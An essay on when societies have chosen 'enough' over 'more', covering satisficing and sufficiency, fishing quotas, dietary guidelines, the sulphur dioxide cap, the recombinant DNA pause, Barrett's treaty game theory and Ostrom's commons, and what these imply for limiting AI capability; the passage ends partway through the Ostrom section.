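# When societies chose enough over more: diet, fishing, pollution, recombinant DNA, and whether AI capability could follow

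## What it means to choose enough instead of more

Food, fish, electric power and scientific knowledge were scarce for most of history, so people usually tried to get as much of them as they could. Now and then a society, or a profession acting for it, sets a limit while more is still available. Four American cases have left a long record: fishing quotas under a 1976 law, official dietary advice from 1980, a cap on sulphur dioxide from power stations under a 1990 law, and the pause of 1974 and 1975 in some research on recombinant DNA (genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms). Limiting AI capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, would involve a similar choice. How relevant the older cases are to proposals for such limits depends on what people gave up in each.

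### Maximizing, satisficing and sufficiency

Maximizing means trying to get as much of a good as possible, while satisficing means taking an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, coined the word "satisfice" in the 1950s. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) uses the example of a person selling a house.

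A person selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. A maximizer would want to know every offer the house might attract and the odds of each, then hold out for the best. A satisficer would take the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon foresaw the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible person prefers $25,000. One of his answers was that offers often come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

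The satisficing seller in this story would accept more money but lacks the knowledge and computing power to find the best price. Simon used chess to show the scale of the problem. From a middle-game position, eight moves by each player allow about a septillion legal variations (a 1 with 24 zeros). By looking only for a clearly won position, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Sufficiency means aiming for an amount that one judges to be enough, and stopping there although more is available. In the house example, the seller has both offers at once, needs $16,000 for the next house, and takes the $16,000. Hardly anyone sells a house that way, because money is useful for almost anything. The idea sounds less odd with other goods. Thomas Princen, a scholar of environmental policy at the University of Michigan and the best-known advocate of sufficiency, writes in *Sufficiency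 and the state* (2022) that he knows when he has drunk enough coffee and when he has drunk too much.

The difference between satisficing and sufficiency matters for whether a limit lasts. Simon (1978) explained in his Nobel lecture that a person's standard of what is acceptable rises when good alternatives are plentiful and falls when they are few. A seller who quickly gets six offers above $15,000 will soon want $18,000. Satisficing alone therefore gives no reason to expect anyone to stop permanently at a fixed amount, since the standard tends to rise as supply grows.

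"Sufficiency" can be a confusing term because, as Spengler (2016) pointed out in *Two types of 'enough'*, theorists of justice use it for a minimum, while environmental researchers mostly use it for a maximum. In the first sense, everyone should have enough to escape deprivation, and the duty ends once they do. The four American cases concern the second sense, a maximum. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, connects the two by defending the view that once everyone has enough, people lose their best justification for damaging the environment further, so reaching the minimum becomes a reason for a maximum.

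A ceiling also needs a purpose. Hartmann (2024), in *Sufficiency as relations of enoughness*, proposes that every claim about sufficiency has the form "enough of X regarding Y". Enough fish for dinner tonight and enough for a healthy stock in ten years are different amounts, and many disputes over limits are about which Y to use.

### Four tests for a real case

A society has chosen enough over more, in a sense that could teach anyone something about future limits, when its case passes four tests.

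1. The good was once scarce. People who never much wanted more of a thing give up nothing by stopping.
2. More was still available when they stopped. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. That was a response to running out.
3. The choice was collective. A person who gives up meat has made a private decision, and the butcher goes on selling to everyone else. Bärnthaler (2024), in *When enough is enough*, draws the line by what happens to the options: a market adds to people's choices and leaves the wasteful ones on the shelf, whereas a sufficiency decision removes some of them, after negotiation over a shared end.
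4. The limit lay below what was attainable. A catch limit of 50,000 tonnes changes nothing if the whole fleet can land only 40,000, however healthy the stock.

None of the four cases passes all four tests without argument. Fishing comes closest, but the fourth test is hard to apply because regulators often work from the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can in theory give every year without shrinking. Whether a limit at that level gives anything up depends on whether one counts only this year's catch or the total over many years.

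### Four things that go by the name of restraint

A fishing quota limits the very thing people want. Boats could land more fish this season, but the law stops them. If such a limit holds, it is direct evidence that people will accept less of something they want, at least for a time.

The sulphur dioxide ceiling limited a harmful by-product of generating electricity. Power companies could burn low-sulphur coal or clean their smoke and still sell as much electricity as before. The case is therefore good evidence about how to write, measure and enforce a cap on an industry, but much weaker evidence about whether people will give up something they want. This distinction matters for AI because it is unclear whether the dangers of a capable system are a by-product that engineers can remove or part of the capability itself.

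A group of biologists asked colleagues to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Such a pause is temporary. It can show whether scientists will hold back while competitors might go ahead, but scientists who agree to wait have not agreed to give up the experiments for good.

A public body publishes dietary guidelines that advise how much fat or sugar is too much, and each person is free to ignore them. The case therefore tests how much an official "enough" can achieve without enforcement.

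Treating these as the same can lead to opposite conclusions. The success of a sulphur cap seems to show that societies can accept less, and the failure of dietary advice seems to show that they cannot, but neither measure limited the thing people wanted.

### Is "enough" only a better-counted maximum?

To economists, enough is the point at which the next unit does more harm than good, so a person who stops there is still maximizing once all the harms are counted. Fertilizer is a simple example. Econlib's *Human Flourishing and Marginal Utility* notes that the first applications raise a crop a great deal, later ones raise it less, and eventually more fertilizer can damage the soil.

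Suppose that a bag costs $12 and that some of each bag washes into a river that the neighbours use. The figures are invented.

| Bag | Extra crop | Price of bag | Harm to river | Net gain from this bag | Total net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $50 | $12 | $2 | $36 | $36 |
| 2nd | $40 | $12 | $6 | $22 | $58 |
| 3rd | $30 | $12 | $12 | $6 | $64 |
| 4th | $20 | $12 | $20 | −$12 | $52 |
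| 5th | $10 | $12 | $30 | −$32 | $20 |
| 6th | −$10 | $12 | $42 | −$64 | −$44 |

Five bags of fertilizer give a farmer the biggest harvest, with $150 of extra crop. Four bags give the most profit if the farmer ignores the harm that runoff into the river does to neighbours, because the fifth bag costs $12 and adds only $10 of crop. Three bags are best if the neighbours' losses count too. They add $120 of crop and leave the valley as a whole $64 better off, compared with $20 for five bags.

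The ecological economist Herman Daly applied the same reasoning to whole economies. In Our World's *Three Limits to Growth*, he distinguished a "futility limit", where another unit of production gives no more satisfaction even if it costs nothing, from an "economic limit", where the cost of the next unit equals its benefit. The economic limit always comes first, and Daly called growth beyond it uneconomic. He expected most economists to answer that new technology keeps raising the benefits and cutting the costs, so the limit keeps receding. He replied that nobody can schedule an invention, and that some inventions, such as leaded petrol and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, have moved the limit closer.

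Princen treats sufficiency as a different principle. Penguin Random House's summary of his 2005 book *The Logic of Sufficiency* describes its subject as "goods that are good only to a point". Nayar (2006), in a review with the same title, explains the book's central idea, which is that doing something more and more eventually becomes excessive. Princen objects that efficiency, the ratio of output to input, has no stopping point. A firm that learns to use less fuel per tonne tends to use the saving to produce more. His earlier article *Principles for Sustainability* (Princen, 2003) listed what he would put in efficiency's place: restraint, precaution, "polluter pays", "zero" and "reverse onus", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

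Costanza (2006), in *Enough is enough*, reviewed Princen's book warmly but called its opposition between efficiency and sufficiency a "false dichotomy". Costanza argued that efficiency can serve conservation as easily as growth, depending on the goal. Aiming for lasting human well-being, rather than for "more", which no amount can satisfy, gives "enough" a definite meaning, and people can then reach it efficiently. Some of Princen's own wording supports this view. Nayar reports that the book defines restraint as using less of a resource than one could in the short term in exchange for long-term benefits. Such exchanges are ordinary economics, as is the "polluter pays" principle.

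The economist can always adjust the figures afterwards to fit whatever limit people chose. Suppose the valley agrees on two bags, one fewer than the calculated optimum. The economist can conclude that the neighbours value the river more than the table showed, and raise the third bag's harm from $12 to $19, which makes two bags the optimum. But a method that can justify any limit after people choose it gives little help in predicting which one they will choose.

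It also assumes that somebody can estimate the harm. Simon had met the same argument from the economist George Stigler, who treated satisficing as a form of maximizing in which the search for a better offer is one more cost. Simon had shown that the two could be formally equivalent, but he objected that real people cannot do the calculation. As a young man in Milwaukee he had watched two sets of officials fight over whether to spend a playground budget on upkeep or on supervising play. The textbook method was to divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return, but the officials had no measure of the return and did not agree on what a playground was for. A committee weighing an untried biological experiment is in a worse position still, and "reverse onus" is a rule for deciding who must wait while the harm is unknown.

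Daly (1992), in *Allocation, distribution, and scale*, argued that tradable permits to pollute or to deplete a resource make sense only if policy keeps three goals distinct: efficient allocation, fair distribution and a sustainable overall scale. Trading can move a fixed number of permits to where they are worth most, but someone has to decide that number separately, before trading begins.

The two accounts lead to different decisions when the good becomes more valuable. If the price of the crop doubles, the fourth bag brings in $40 against $32 of costs. A valley that is maximizing, with every cost counted, raises its limit from three bags to four, while a valley that has decided how much fertilizer its river should take keeps its limit at three. The test is imperfect because harm sometimes rises abruptly. If the third bag would poison the wells, no likely crop price would justify it, and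 a maximizer would hold the limit as firmly as Princen would. Where harm rises gradually, what happens to a limit after prices, profits or rivalries change is better evidence of the principle behind it than anything its founders wrote at the time.

The four cases differ in how much there was to move.

| Case | Date | Who set the limit | What it covered | Whether it bound anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
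| Dietary guidelines | From 1980 | US agriculture and health departments | Nothing; advice to avoid too much fat, sugar and salt | No eater, though federal school lunches later had to follow the advice |
| Fishing quotas | Law of 1976, with compulsory annual limits after a 2006 amendment | Regional councils and the federal government | Catch from each stock | Yes, fishing boats, by law |
| Sulphur dioxide cap | Law of 1990, in force from 1995 | US Congress | Total emissions from power stations | Yes, power companies, by law |
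| Recombinant DNA | Pause 1974–75; federal rules from 1976 | A committee of biologists under Paul Berg; then the National Institutes of Health, which funds US medical research | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Nobody in law during the pause; from 1976, laboratories with federal money |

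## The view that societies can choose restraint, and often have

Four cases are a small sample, and some writers think a full list of societies that held back would be far longer. They are responding to the intuitive idea that somebody will build any technology that is possible and useful. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on philosophy and AI, quotes and disputes the blunter claim that the future course of civilization "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. If that claim is true, a limit on AI capability could change who builds the most capable systems but not whether they exist.

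### What nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas described "a surprising array of cases" in which states or firms delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology, even though many people at the time thought it inevitable. His working list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more investigation.

His main argument is that people who judge from memory how often restraint works miss many of the successes. They remember the atomic bomb and the treaties that failed to prevent an arms race, but a weapon that somebody sketched and then dropped becomes a footnote or leaves no public record. Even when a dropped project is well known, people looking back tend to assume that it could never have worked, and so mistake a decision for a technical failure.

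The motives in his examples vary. The United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences because of risks and treaty commitments. Work on nuclear-powered aircraft ended because of cost as well as risk. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions.

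Only some of these are choices to stop at enough. The sawmill investors, for example, held back because they misunderstood the law. Maas also seems to get the motive wrong in at least one case, when he credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. The United States seeded clouds from 1967 to lengthen the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply roads, and it stopped in 1972, two days after a journalist exposed the operation. The treaty against weather warfare opened for signature in 1977, so it cannot explain why the Americans stopped, though it may explain why nobody has openly started again.

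### Valuable technologies left alone

Katja Grace, co-founder of the AI research group AI Impacts, started from economics instead. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines are worthless, so nobody makes them. She also listed ten areas where she guessed that the value was large and that worries about safety or ethics had drastically slowed progress. They include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, human cloning and genetics, where she cited the often-mentioned pause on recombinant DNA research. In medicine, she wrote, the US drug regulator barred human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year.

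She also pointed to a delay that nobody intended. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year. Because such a large reward went unclaimed for so long, she concluded that people make real choices about technology "in the face of economic forces that are feebler than commonly thought".

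Grace offered her list as guesses, and a guess that a technology was valuable is weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter rule. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. A drug company that drops a pill for fear of lawsuits doesn't count, because it is protecting itself. The group's list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases that its researchers have investigated.

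| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | International organisations and large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups blocked the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
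| Vaccine challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but earn little credit for speed |

AI Impacts lists another eleven plausible cases that it has not investigated, including airships, nanotechnology and the food taboos of most human cultures.

Rick Korzekwa summed up the three investigated cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). He said their main weakness is that, although the value to the world was huge, it is unclear how much of it anyone could have captured. A COVID-19 vaccine that arrived two months earlier would have saved many lives, but its maker might have sold about as many doses. He could not tell whether the incentive in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The vaccine case also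 fits AI Impacts' own rule badly. An ethics board takes the blame if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, so its caution protects the board as well as the volunteers.

Korzekwa's more useful finding is that a restraint can strengthen itself. Nuclear plants got cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Then opposition and regulation cut the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high price became a further reason not to build. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and they block the experiments that could show it. Taboos on discussion seem more fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

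### Which cases resemble AI?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thinks lists like these compare AI with the wrong things. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave* groups AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which spread through a whole economy and lead to further inventions. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press of its own until 1727, and Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, but both eventually gave way.

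One answer is that two centuries is a long time, and people who want to slow AI would gladly settle for much less. Another is that electricity and AI may affect an economy in similar ways, but stopping them would be very different. Individual inventors such as Gutenberg developed many of the older technologies, whereas a handful of very rich companies build the most capable AI systems, amid rivalry between the United States and China. A fair comparison would therefore match AI on who is developing the technology, what commercial, scientific and military value they see in it, and why other people want to stop it. Those reasons include whether people fear a future catastrophe and whether an accident has already shown the danger. At least six fields match on some of these points, and each involved protest or public campaigning.

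- **Nuclear power.** A German law of 2010 extended the life of the country's reactors and offered their owners about €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, mass protests and the rise of the Greens led Angela Merkel's government to reverse course. The last reactors closed in April 2023, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Sweden could have built a bomb by the late 1950s and formally gave up the idea in 1968. Public opinion had turned against it, but its leaders also doubted that a small arsenal would deter anyone, and the money was competing with the welfare state.
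- **Genetically modified crops.** Europe had in effect stopped approving new ones by 1999, despite expensive lobbying by the industry, and came to grow about 0.05% of the world's total.
- **Geoengineering.** Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021, with no particles on board, to test their equipment. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in a public letter, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harvard ended the project in 2024.
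- **Fossil fuels and CFCs.** Campaigners won tighter limits on carbon dioxide in Britain and on CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer. Carbon dioxide is a by-product, though, and CFC makers were already developing replacements for what they sold.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best of these examples of a society choosing restraint, because the country closed working reactors that it knew were profitable. Even so, Germans went on using electricity from other sources, just as European farmers went on growing ordinary maize. A substitute for a more capable AI system is harder to name, since buyers want the capability itself.

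Maas concedes that some of the conditions that helped past restraint are weak or missing for AI. Projects were easier to abandon when their payoff was distant and uncertain and they earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. A nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies, while AI companies can sell each model as they go. He also thinks AI lacks many of the features that made bans on particular weapons possible, which is a problem for any proposed AI treaty.

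Korzekwa added two problems. Inspectors can spot a nuclear plant early in its construction, but they may be unable to tell a data centre that is training an AI model from one that is updating a search engine. Doubling the number of nuclear plants also roughly doubles the risk, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, limits on AI would have to work better than those on nuclear power.

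### Given up, or never any good?

Nobody has published a count of how many of the 160 candidates ended because the technology looked useless or cost too much, but the essay's ten entries on deliberate abandonment give a rough idea. Two list risk or treaties as the motive, and a third, which includes nuclear-powered aircraft, lists risk alongside cost. Six give no motive. The remaining entry describes DARPA moving its money to computing with nearer-term uses. Maas says that worries about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure explain only "a few cases".

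AI Impacts and Maas also disagree about Excalibur, a proposed American X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Maas includes it among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaties. AI Impacts lists it separately from the resisted temptations, alongside the "AI winters", the periods when funders lost faith in AI.

Evidence can sometimes show why a particular society held back from a technology. If a country already had a working version, as Germany did, it did not stop because the technology was useless. The same is true if a neighbour with similar needs went ahead and benefited. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy has since bought electricity from countries that kept their reactors. Dates can also help, as they do with the weather programme. A limit that survives after the technology becomes cheaper or more urgent was probably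 more than a judgment that the technology was not worth having. Excalibur offers little evidence of restraint by these tests, since nobody ever had a working version and no other country has fielded one.

Maas writes that critics looking back assume governments "would have raced for" a technology "if they thought there was a chance". He accepts that this is sometimes true. But political instability, bureaucratic infighting and diplomatic haggling, as well as technical failure, stopped projects, and law and policy can affect some of the non-technical obstacles. He judges the record of restraint "still better than would be expected from the perspective of rational interests".

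This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nothing useful can be stopped. It is weaker support for the claim that societies *choose* to stop, because a project that ends when ministries quarrel was not stopped by anyone's judgment of what is enough. The 160 cases are also hard to interpret without knowing how many technologies people pursued. Most ideas come to nothing, so a patient researcher could make such a list very long. Missing records can also make restraint look more common than it was, as well as less. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly went on developing them, so a survey made in 1980 would have counted it as a case of restraint.

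The difference between a useless technology and a forbidden one may matter less for dangerous AI. Grace argued that an AI system that would probably destroy the world if used is worthless to its owner, so no one has an economic incentive to build it. That argument depends on builders seeing the danger, and she allowed that they might be "very committed to being wrong".

### Communities that built rules around enough

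Princen makes a stronger claim than Maas or Grace. He says that some communities went beyond dropping a project, and organised their working lives around a limit and did well. He admits that such cases may be trivial as a share of any economy but calls them "harbingers of a different economy", in a passage from *The Logic of Sufficiency* reproduced on Thought Leader, a South African opinion site. Costanza criticised the book but accepted its three main examples as an "existence proof". They are a Californian timber company, the lobster fishery of Monhegan Island in Maine, and Toronto Island, which restricts cars.

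Pacific Lumber, a timber company, owned the largest private stand of redwoods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Tale of Two Owners*, the Murphy family ran it from the turn of the century, mostly cut selectively where rivals cleared whole hillsides, and kept a steady workforce of 900 through the 1970s while other local loggers lost their jobs. That restraint made the company a takeover target. So many valuable trees were still standing that its land was worth much more than its share price implied, and a buyer could borrow the purchase price and repay it by cutting faster. The financier Charles Hurwitz did this in late 1985 in a deal worth about $900 million. The annual harvest rose from 137 million to 248 million board feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm’s Plan to Curb Timber Cutting Called ‘Fairy Tale’*.

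The restraint had therefore been over for twenty years when Princen's book came out in 2005. Pacific Lumber went bankrupt in 2007 with more than $700 million of the debt unpaid, and a court transferred its land to new owners who, according to Humboldt Redwood Company's *New Era for Humboldt's Redwoods*, adopted a policy of not cutting old growth. The company's history shows that a firm can limit its cutting for decades and prosper, but that a single sale can end a rule that depends on one family's control.

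Monhegan's rules have lasted better. According to Yankee Magazine's *Trap Day on Monhegan*, the island's lobstermen agreed early in the twentieth century not to catch small lobsters, and later agreed to limit how many people could fish. By the 1990s they were in dispute with mainland boats, and in 1998 the state legislature gave the island its own fishing zone. Fishermen's Voice's *Monhegan Trap Day* (2007) counted thirteen boats there, with up to 600 traps each.

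The islanders fished only in winter, when lobsters used to fetch a premium price. Then supply grew, the premium faded, and they asked for a longer season. State officials could not change the rules on economic grounds, so they asked the islanders to accept fewer traps in return, and the limit fell to 300. The cut hurt, and one lobsterman told the Maine Lobstermen's Community Alliance, "We were losing people." In 2012 the limit went up to 400, according to the Boothbay Register's *Monhegan Trap Day 2012* (2012). The islanders renegotiated when the price changed, as a maximizer would, but they still accepted a limit.

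State rules, as published in Justia's *Code of Maine Rules*, now allow no more than 17 registered fishers on Monhegan, few enough to know one another's boats. Princen has other small examples, such as Swiss dairy commons and cod fishing in northern Norway. But in an admiring review of his book on the blog How to Save the World, the reviewer doubted that decisions of this kind could work for a city of 20 million people that imports almost everything. Princen partly agrees in his later article, *Sufficiency and the state*. He finds sufficiency among individuals and organisations, but argues that states exist to build up surpluses and will resist it. On Monhegan, however, the state supported restraint. Without the 1998 law, mainland boats could have gone on setting traps in the water that the islanders were leaving alone.

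## The view that limits last only when they pay the people limited

An economist can explain Monhegan's limits on lobster fishing without supposing that the islanders thought they had enough. Once they had their own fishing zone, a lobster left in the water would probably end up in an islander's trap later. On this account, people keep to a limit as long as it leaves them better off than breaking it would. If that is right, a long list of past restraints will contain very few that required anyone to give up much.

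Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has developed this view in detail for treaties. In a law-journal article, Barrett (2000) explained that no country has to sign a treaty, and often nobody can make a country that has signed keep its word. A treaty that works therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it than by leaving, even with no outside authority to punish it. In his book *Environment and Statecraft*, he concluded that a few environmental treaties are self-enforcing and that most barely change what states do.

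### Ten countries and one pollutant

Suppose ten countries emit the same pollutant. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 4, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it.

A country that cuts alone pays 4 and gets back 1, so it loses 3. If all ten cut, each receives 10 and pays 4, a gain of 6. But a country that doesn't cut while the other nine do receives 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a country is better off by 3 if it doesn't cut. Every country can work this out, so nobody cuts and each ends up with 0 when it could have had 6. Economists use the term free-riding for benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself.

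Countries have often failed to keep promises to cut emissions on their own, as one would expect from the example. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut individually. None of them kept its pledge, according to Barrett (2008) in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, and world emissions had risen 32% by 2004.

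A treaty helps less than one might expect. Economists usually call a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, a test from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. If members do whatever is best for them as a group, three members would not cut, because each would receive 3 for a cost of 4. Five members would gain 1 each. If one of the five left, the other four could only break even by cutting, so they might well stop, and the leaver would lose its gain of 1, which gives it a reason to stay. With six members that reason disappears, because the remaining five would go on cutting and the leaver would collect 5 instead of 2.

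The treaty therefore ends up with four or five members, while the other countries benefit without contributing. With five members, the ten countries gain 30 in total, half of the 60 they could have gained.

The size of the treaty does not depend on how many countries there are. A hundred countries with the same costs and benefits would still produce a treaty with four or five members. Using different numbers, Barrett and Dannenberg found in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) that three countries would join however many there were. A review of the theory in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) says two or three countries typically join when nothing else encourages them to.

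Larger treaties can hold in this game, but mostly when they achieve little. If the cost of a cut were 9.5, all ten countries would stay in, each gaining only 0.5, because if one left, cutting would no longer be worthwhile for the other nine. Barrett (1998) proved in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though depending on the problem, three can be too many or 200 can be small enough.

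Countries deal with one another year after year, so they could also threaten to stop cutting for good if anybody cheats. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, considered such threats, but counted only those that countries would still want to carry out after someone cheated. In the ten-country example, if one country cheats, the other nine still gain 5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so the cheat can expect them to keep cutting. Barrett found that treaties do little when many countries share a resource, with or without repeated dealings.

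### What would make cutting pay

If a new technology lowers the cost of a cut from 4 to 0.8, a country that cuts alone spends 0.8 and gets back 1, so every country cuts even without a treaty. If they had signed one, they would all comply, but the treaty would not be the reason they cut.

With the cost back at 4, the countries that cut could restrict trade with those that don't. If this takes 4 from an outsider facing nine members, a country in that position gets 5 by not cutting and 6 by cutting, so nobody leaves. But a penalty needs members to impose it. The table assumes that each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's result by four-ninths of a unit, and shows one country's result according to how many others cut.

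| Other countries that cut | Cut, at a cost of 4 | Hold back, no penalty | Hold back, with penalty | Cut, at a cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 9.2 |

With the penalty, a country does better to join only if at least seven others have joined. Full participation and no participation are both stable, so the penalty does not determine which occurs. If outsiders retaliate with equal restrictions, the number needed rises to eight. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" of this kind in 2015, assuming that all countries would first agree not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that any country would keep such a promise.

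They tested the idea on students in Germany, who played in groups of five for small sums. Each group could keep trade separate from contributions to a common good, or link the two so that those who did not contribute lost trade. In the version where trade was worth less, 20 groups could link them with a single vote. All 20 tried it, and fewer than half managed to cooperate. In another 20 groups, linking took four votes out of five and bound those who had voted for it. Three-quarters of these groups tried it, and they succeeded. A treaty can copy the second arrangement by taking effect only once enough countries have joined, so that countries lose nothing by signing early. In a separate experiment, Barrett found that many groups kept choosing the game with the higher possible payoff, although they did better in a less ambitious one that they could sustain.

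Actual penalties differ in whether the punisher wants to impose them. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, and George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could refuse to join the next period unless it got a generous limit, so in practice it chose its own punishment. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30% above that target.

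Barrett also argues that fixing one weakness of a treaty tends to weaken it in another way. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan would join only if they could count more of the carbon their forests absorb. Participation held up, but the treaty cut emissions by less.

The remaining possibility is that the limit raises the incomes of the people under it. Suppose scarcity raises the price of what the countries sell, and each country that cuts earns an extra 3.5. The net cost of a cut falls to 0.5, and again everyone cuts. But a higher price usually benefits all sellers, including those who did not cut, which is why cartels have so much trouble with cheats. The extra income supports the limit only if the people who hold back can keep others from collecting it, as Monhegan's fishing zone allows the islanders to do.

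The view therefore predicts that a limit will last where people have a cheap substitute, where members can penalize outsiders, or where the limit raises the incomes of the people it restrains. Elsewhere, it predicts that people will evade the limit, steadily loosen it or fail to agree on one.

### Limits that suited somebody

A stronger version of the view holds that the celebrated limits served other interests from the start. Barrett noted that the companies that made ozone-destroying chemicals were the best placed to sell the replacements, and historians have traced the maximum sustainable yield to American diplomacy as much as to biology. On this view, interested parties describe rules they already wanted as restraint.

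Almost any limit helps somebody, so finding a beneficiary afterwards is weak evidence that self-interest explains the limit. The evidence would be stronger if the beneficiaries had pushed for the limit before it passed, or if the people who stood to lose could have blocked it and did not try.

Political scientists have made a related objection to Barrett's approach. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed data, archives and interviews and found weak evidence that free-riding explains climate policy. They put more weight on the conflict within each country between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose. In a comment, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) summarize the two predictions at stake: that countries respond to one another's policies, and that they do little without a formal agreement.

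The first of those predictions does not follow from the ten-country example. A country there does better by 3 if it doesn't cut, whether none of the others cut or all nine do, so a government that ignores its neighbours' policies is behaving as the example implies. Action without a treaty is harder for Barrett to explain, unless it cost little. A country that spends 0.8 to get 1 needs no agreement, but one that knowingly spends 4 to get 1 contradicts the theory, so both sides need to know what the action cost.

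### Limits that users kept themselves

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected evidence that people can escape the ten countries' trap on their own. Many scholars had accepted the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that herders who share an open pasture will inevitably ruin it. Some concluded that the government must run such a resource, and others that private owners must.

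*Governing the commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes how fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, devised their own system for sharing fishing spots. They listed the spots, drew lots for them each year and rotated so that every boat had an equal chance at the best ones. Anyone who sneaked into a good spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was, so the fishers monitored one another by going to work. They settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. They took about ten years of trial and error to get the system right. Alanya is better evidence of self-government than of sufficiency, because the rules allocate spots but do not cap the total catch.

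Larger comparisons support her. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, published as *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), reports on 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-run systems were likely to grow more rice, share water more fairly and stay in better repair than government-run ones. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom and colleagues, 1999) reports that on one stretch of Asian grassland, more than a third of the Chinese part had degraded, compared with only a tenth of the Mongolian part, where herders had kept traditional group property.

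Ostrom looked for particular rules that worked everywhere and gave up, because successful groups used so many different ones. She found broader regularities instead, and called them design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's costs are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
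4. Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch both the resource and how much people take.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognizes their right to make rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, small groups work within larger ones.

A review of more than 100 studies found that two-thirds confirmed the pattern, in which lasting systems had most of the principles and failed ones lacked most of them.

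Her laboratory experiments show more clearly where the standard theory goes wrong. Eight people shared a resource that gave the group its highest return if they invested 36 tokens in total. The theory predicted that they would invest 64, and players who could not communicate invested even more. Players who could talk face to face did much better, although nothing enforced their promises. In some groups, players could pay a fee to fine one another. A purely self-interested player would never do this, but many players did. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum.

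Rules from outside could make things worse. In an experiment in Colombia, villagers who faced an official harvest limit and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection took more from a forest than villagers who had no rule but could talk to each other.

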